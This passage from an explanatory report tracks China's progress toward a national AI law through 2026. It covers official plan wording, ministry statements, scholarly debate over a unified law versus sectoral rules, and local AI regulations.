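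In all three cases an important provision appeared only in the last draft or the final text, too late for public consultation on its wording. Since the Commission's staff do most of the work on such revisions, they very probably handled the wording of Article 20. It is less clear whose idea the article was. The Cyberspace Administration, as co-drafter, could have suggested it, and the Party leadership may have wanted it, given Wang's references to Xi's instructions.

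## What has been said about when China will pass an AI law?

No Chinese authority appears to have set a public date for a national AI law. The State Council and its ministries have promised to work on one since 2023, in wording that has changed several times. The Standing Committee has committed only to research and drafting, with a review at an unspecified time.

| Date | Who | Wording on AI, in translation |
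|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council plan | A draft AI Law is among the bills the cabinet is preparing to submit |
| May 2024 | State Council plan | The same entry |
| May 2025 | State Council plan | "Advance legislative work" for the healthy development of AI |
| 9 March 2026 | Zhao Leji, Standing Committee chairman | "Strengthen legislative research" |
| 12 March 2026 | He Rong, justice minister | Accelerate research on legislation |
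| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | "Accelerate comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May 2026 | Standing Committee plan | Press on with research and drafting; review "as circumstances warrant" |
| 27 May 2026 | Wu Zeng, vice-minister of justice | Speed up research on comprehensive legislation and move it forward |
| 31 July 2026 | Jiang Yi, planning agency spokesperson | "Speed up the legislative process of the AI Law" |
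| 3 November 2026 | Wang Ruomeng, planning agency official | Speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation |

### The State Council's plans

The AI Law's entries in the State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans were weaker than many news reports suggested. The plans distinguish between bills that the State Council will submit to the Standing Committee and bills that it is preparing to submit, and the AI Law was in the second group both times. The State Council submitted no AI bill in either year. In its 2025 plan, it replaced the title "AI Law" with "legislative work", which could mean a statute, a State Council regulation or several smaller texts.

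The 2026 plan partly returned to the earlier position. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes the plan's call for "comprehensive legislation", which suggests a single text covering all industries. The plan also calls for faster lawmaking on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It still does not mention an "AI Law" or promise to submit a bill.

Other entries in the same plan are firmer. The cabinet said it would submit a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and was preparing to submit a law against cybercrime, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The cybercrime bill therefore had the same status in 2026 as the AI Law had in 2023 and 2024. The traffic bill reached the Standing Committee on 25 August, just over three months after the plan came out, and it includes a safety regime for self-driving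 cars, People's Daily reported.

### The Standing Committee's plans and work report

AI legislation was already a preparatory project in the Standing Committee's 2025 plan, according to *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, by BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The headline is misleading because the proposal came from individual NPC delegates, who submit hundreds each year, and the congress had not adopted it. The NPC's special committees must respond to the delegates, but Changhao Wei, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of the AI Law in the committees' latest year-end reports.

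AI stayed on the preparatory list in 2026, where the NPC Standing Committee grouped it with fiscal and tax systems, support for agriculture and online violence. The entry leaves the drafting to "relevant parties" (有关方面), so it does not show whether the Commission, a ministry or another body is in charge.

The plan's clause on unlisted bills could offer a faster route to an AI law, because it covers laws needed to develop "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Legal Daily describes AI as an important engine of such growth.

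The chairman's work report in March similarly distinguished AI from more advanced legislative projects. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2026) said the legislature "will formulate" laws on state-owned assets, medical security and childcare, among others. On AI, he promised only to "strengthen legislative research". Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong spoke of speeding up research on AI legislation but gave a date only for airspace management regulations, which he said would come out that year, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

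### Statements from the ministries

At a press conference on 27 May, Wu Zeng of the Justice Ministry promised to speed up research on comprehensive AI legislation, Ji reported. Huang Wei, the Commission's deputy director, went through all 34 bills in the top two groups of the Standing Committee's plan. According to a summary by GMT8 Press, Huang mentioned the preparatory projects only collectively and did not mention AI. Wu used to be a deputy director of the Commission too, so readers could easily attribute the AI remark to the Commission by mistake.

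The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, used the strongest wording of the year. It is separate from the Legislative Affairs Commission. On 31 July its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" (人工智能法), a title the State Council's plan had dropped. The promise came last in a list of industrial policies, after basic research and test centres for AI applications, according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The NDRC can help with a draft and press for it, but only the State Council can submit a government bill.

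By November the agency had returned to the broader phrase. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its high-technology department, said on 3 November that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation to give AI law its main structure. The agency would also pursue separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and added that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Jiang's "AI Law" may have been shorthand for the same project.

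A third remark from that autumn is less informative about timing. At a symposium on international commercial law, Yang Xiangbin, head of the Justice Ministry's bureau for public legal services, called for progress on "AI-related legislation", Beijing News' *司法部杨向斌* (2026) reported on 2 November. Yang's recommendation also covered several other subjects, including judicial assistance between countries.

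### What the Commission itself has said

The Commission's spokespersons Zang Tiewei, Wang Xiang and Huang Haihua have all briefed the press on technology bills or legislative plans, but none of them is known to have said when an AI law might pass. Wang's remarks in October 2025 were about the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law. Yicai's short report on Huang's briefing of 30 October 2026 lists the bills for the coming session and does not mention an AI law. The spokespersons may have said more elsewhere, and because most questions are apparently arranged in advance, their silence is weak evidence of what the Commission thinks.

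An article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the Commission's Research Office, is the closest thing to a view from inside the Commission. It appeared in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society* and builds on a speech Wang gave in 2024. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported on 20 April that the article set out new priorities but kept to earlier policy thinking. MLex's summary mentions no timetable, and its headline overstates the significance of an article by one staff member. The article does show that someone on the staff has been working on the question for at least two years.

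### Sectoral rules first, or one law?

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should keep regulating AI field by field and wait to write a unified law until conditions are ripe. Zhi said narrow rules had already dealt with specific problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. AI also differs so much between industries, Zhi argued, that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local legislation would provide experience for a national law.

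Asked when that time would come, Zhi said that lawmakers must first understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it, and how well the existing rules work. These conditions are reasonable but hard to use as a test, because AI changes so quickly that someone could always argue that lawmakers do not yet understand it.

Others share Zhi's caution. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps", because the wider effects of a new technology may take ten years to become visible. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation treat AI as one thing and overlook differences in stage of development, capability and use. The essay assumes that China will draft a law and focuses on what the law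 should be built around.

Wang Yi, who works at the same institute as Zhi, wants a single dedicated law. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang argues that China's scattered AI rules have no common purpose, so they leave some problems unregulated and regulate others twice. The new law's purpose would be to build trust, which Wang argues comes more readily when people know who has which duties and how to get redress. In Wang's view, lawmakers could then stop trading safety, efficiency and innovation off against one another, because all three depend on trust.

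Zhi's worry about empty principles applies to this proposal, since almost any rule could be defended as building trust. Wang would address this by adding detailed rules on algorithms, data, the parties involved and governance, which would vary by risk and use. These rules would make the law more precise, but writing them would require much of the knowledge that Zhi says lawmakers still lack.

In the same Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University Law School, suggested getting around this problem by concentrating on a framework that identifies the values and interests everyone in the industry must consider and settles who decides which questions and by what procedure. A law can be exact about powers and procedures without prescribing how a hospital or a bank should use AI. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) had proposed something similar in *人工智能立法*, a comparison with the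 EU's AI Act. They recommended combining general and specific provisions and setting clear minimum safety requirements, but warned against letting security concerns spread so far that they hold back industry.

The two camps partly agree. By 2024 most Chinese legal scholars favoured speeding up AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules, according to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法* (2024), a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues. Zhi also expects a unified law eventually, and wants lawmakers to move the requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law within three to five years. This matters because, under China's Administrative Penalty Law, ministry rules can create only warnings, notices of criticism and limited fines.

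The government has not chosen between comprehensive legislation and separate laws on particular subjects. The State Council's 2026 plan and Wang Ruomeng's statement in November each call for both.

### Do Article 20 and local regulations replace a national law?

Officials and scholars mostly treat both as preparation. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law had been in force for four months when the two national plans came out in May 2026. Both plans still included further AI legislation, and the State Council's wording was stronger than in 2025, which suggests the government did not think Article 20 had settled the matter. Zhi called the article a solid legal basis for AI's healthy development but still wanted more legislation. Zhao's work report described the Cybersecurity Law amendment without mentioning AI.

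Local legislatures have been much more active. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. On 17 October, *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's weekly news magazine Liaowang, described a second wave. Hangzhou and Guangdong had published drafts for comment between July and September. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached first review, and Guangzhou was about to begin its third review.

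These drafts still have "promotion" in their titles, but they contain more obligations than the 2022 regulations. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care, finance and justice when people whose interests may be affected ask. Hangzhou's seeks to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. Hangzhou's and Nanjing's would allow limited trials of new technologies whose risks are still uncertain.

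Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Liaowang that the local regulations were exploratory steps toward national ones. Zhang's colleague Wen Yuheng said similar rules in several places showed that a consensus was forming. The similarity may be weaker evidence than Wen suggests, because much of it comes from repeating existing national rules on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. The new provisions on explanations and layoffs are better tests of consensus, but most of them were still drafts in October.

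Local regulations cannot settle questions for the whole country. The scholars and local officials whom Liaowang interviewed wanted national law to settle liability, citizens' rights, governance across regions and China's part in international rules. Some wanted it to state that AI has no legal personality and that humans bear responsibility, and to divide that responsibility among providers, deployers and users. They also wanted clear rules on intellectual property in training data and AI output. Local rules could make a national law less urgent if they work well, or more urgent if companies face conflicting duties in different provinces.

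### The position in December 2026

No official draft of an AI law was public in early December 2026. The drafts in circulation came from academics. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation, labelled unofficial, of a draft by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. A second version of that draft and a separate proposal by scholars had appeared by 2024. Caixin reported on another, from Zhejiang University, in October 2026.

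The Standing Committee's recent agendas contained no AI bill either. Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议8月25日至28日在京举行* (2026) listed none for the session of 25 to 28 August. For the session of 2 to 6 November, the Council of Chairpersons proposed bills on subjects including finance, state-owned assets, Antarctica and criminal procedure. The proposed agenda also included a State Council request to approve the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in July 2025, Xinhua reported on 22 October. Approving the agreement would be a treaty decision, and a domestic AI law would still need its own bill.

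On the last morning of the session, the Council sent five bills to the final vote, none of them on AI. Xinhua's report on that meeting does not mention the agreement, but its list of items is incomplete.

As of 5 December, there was no sign of a published agenda for a late-December session or of a legislative plan for 2027. If the legislature follows the same timetable as for the 2026 plan, it could decide within weeks how the 2027 plan will treat AI but not announce the decision until spring.
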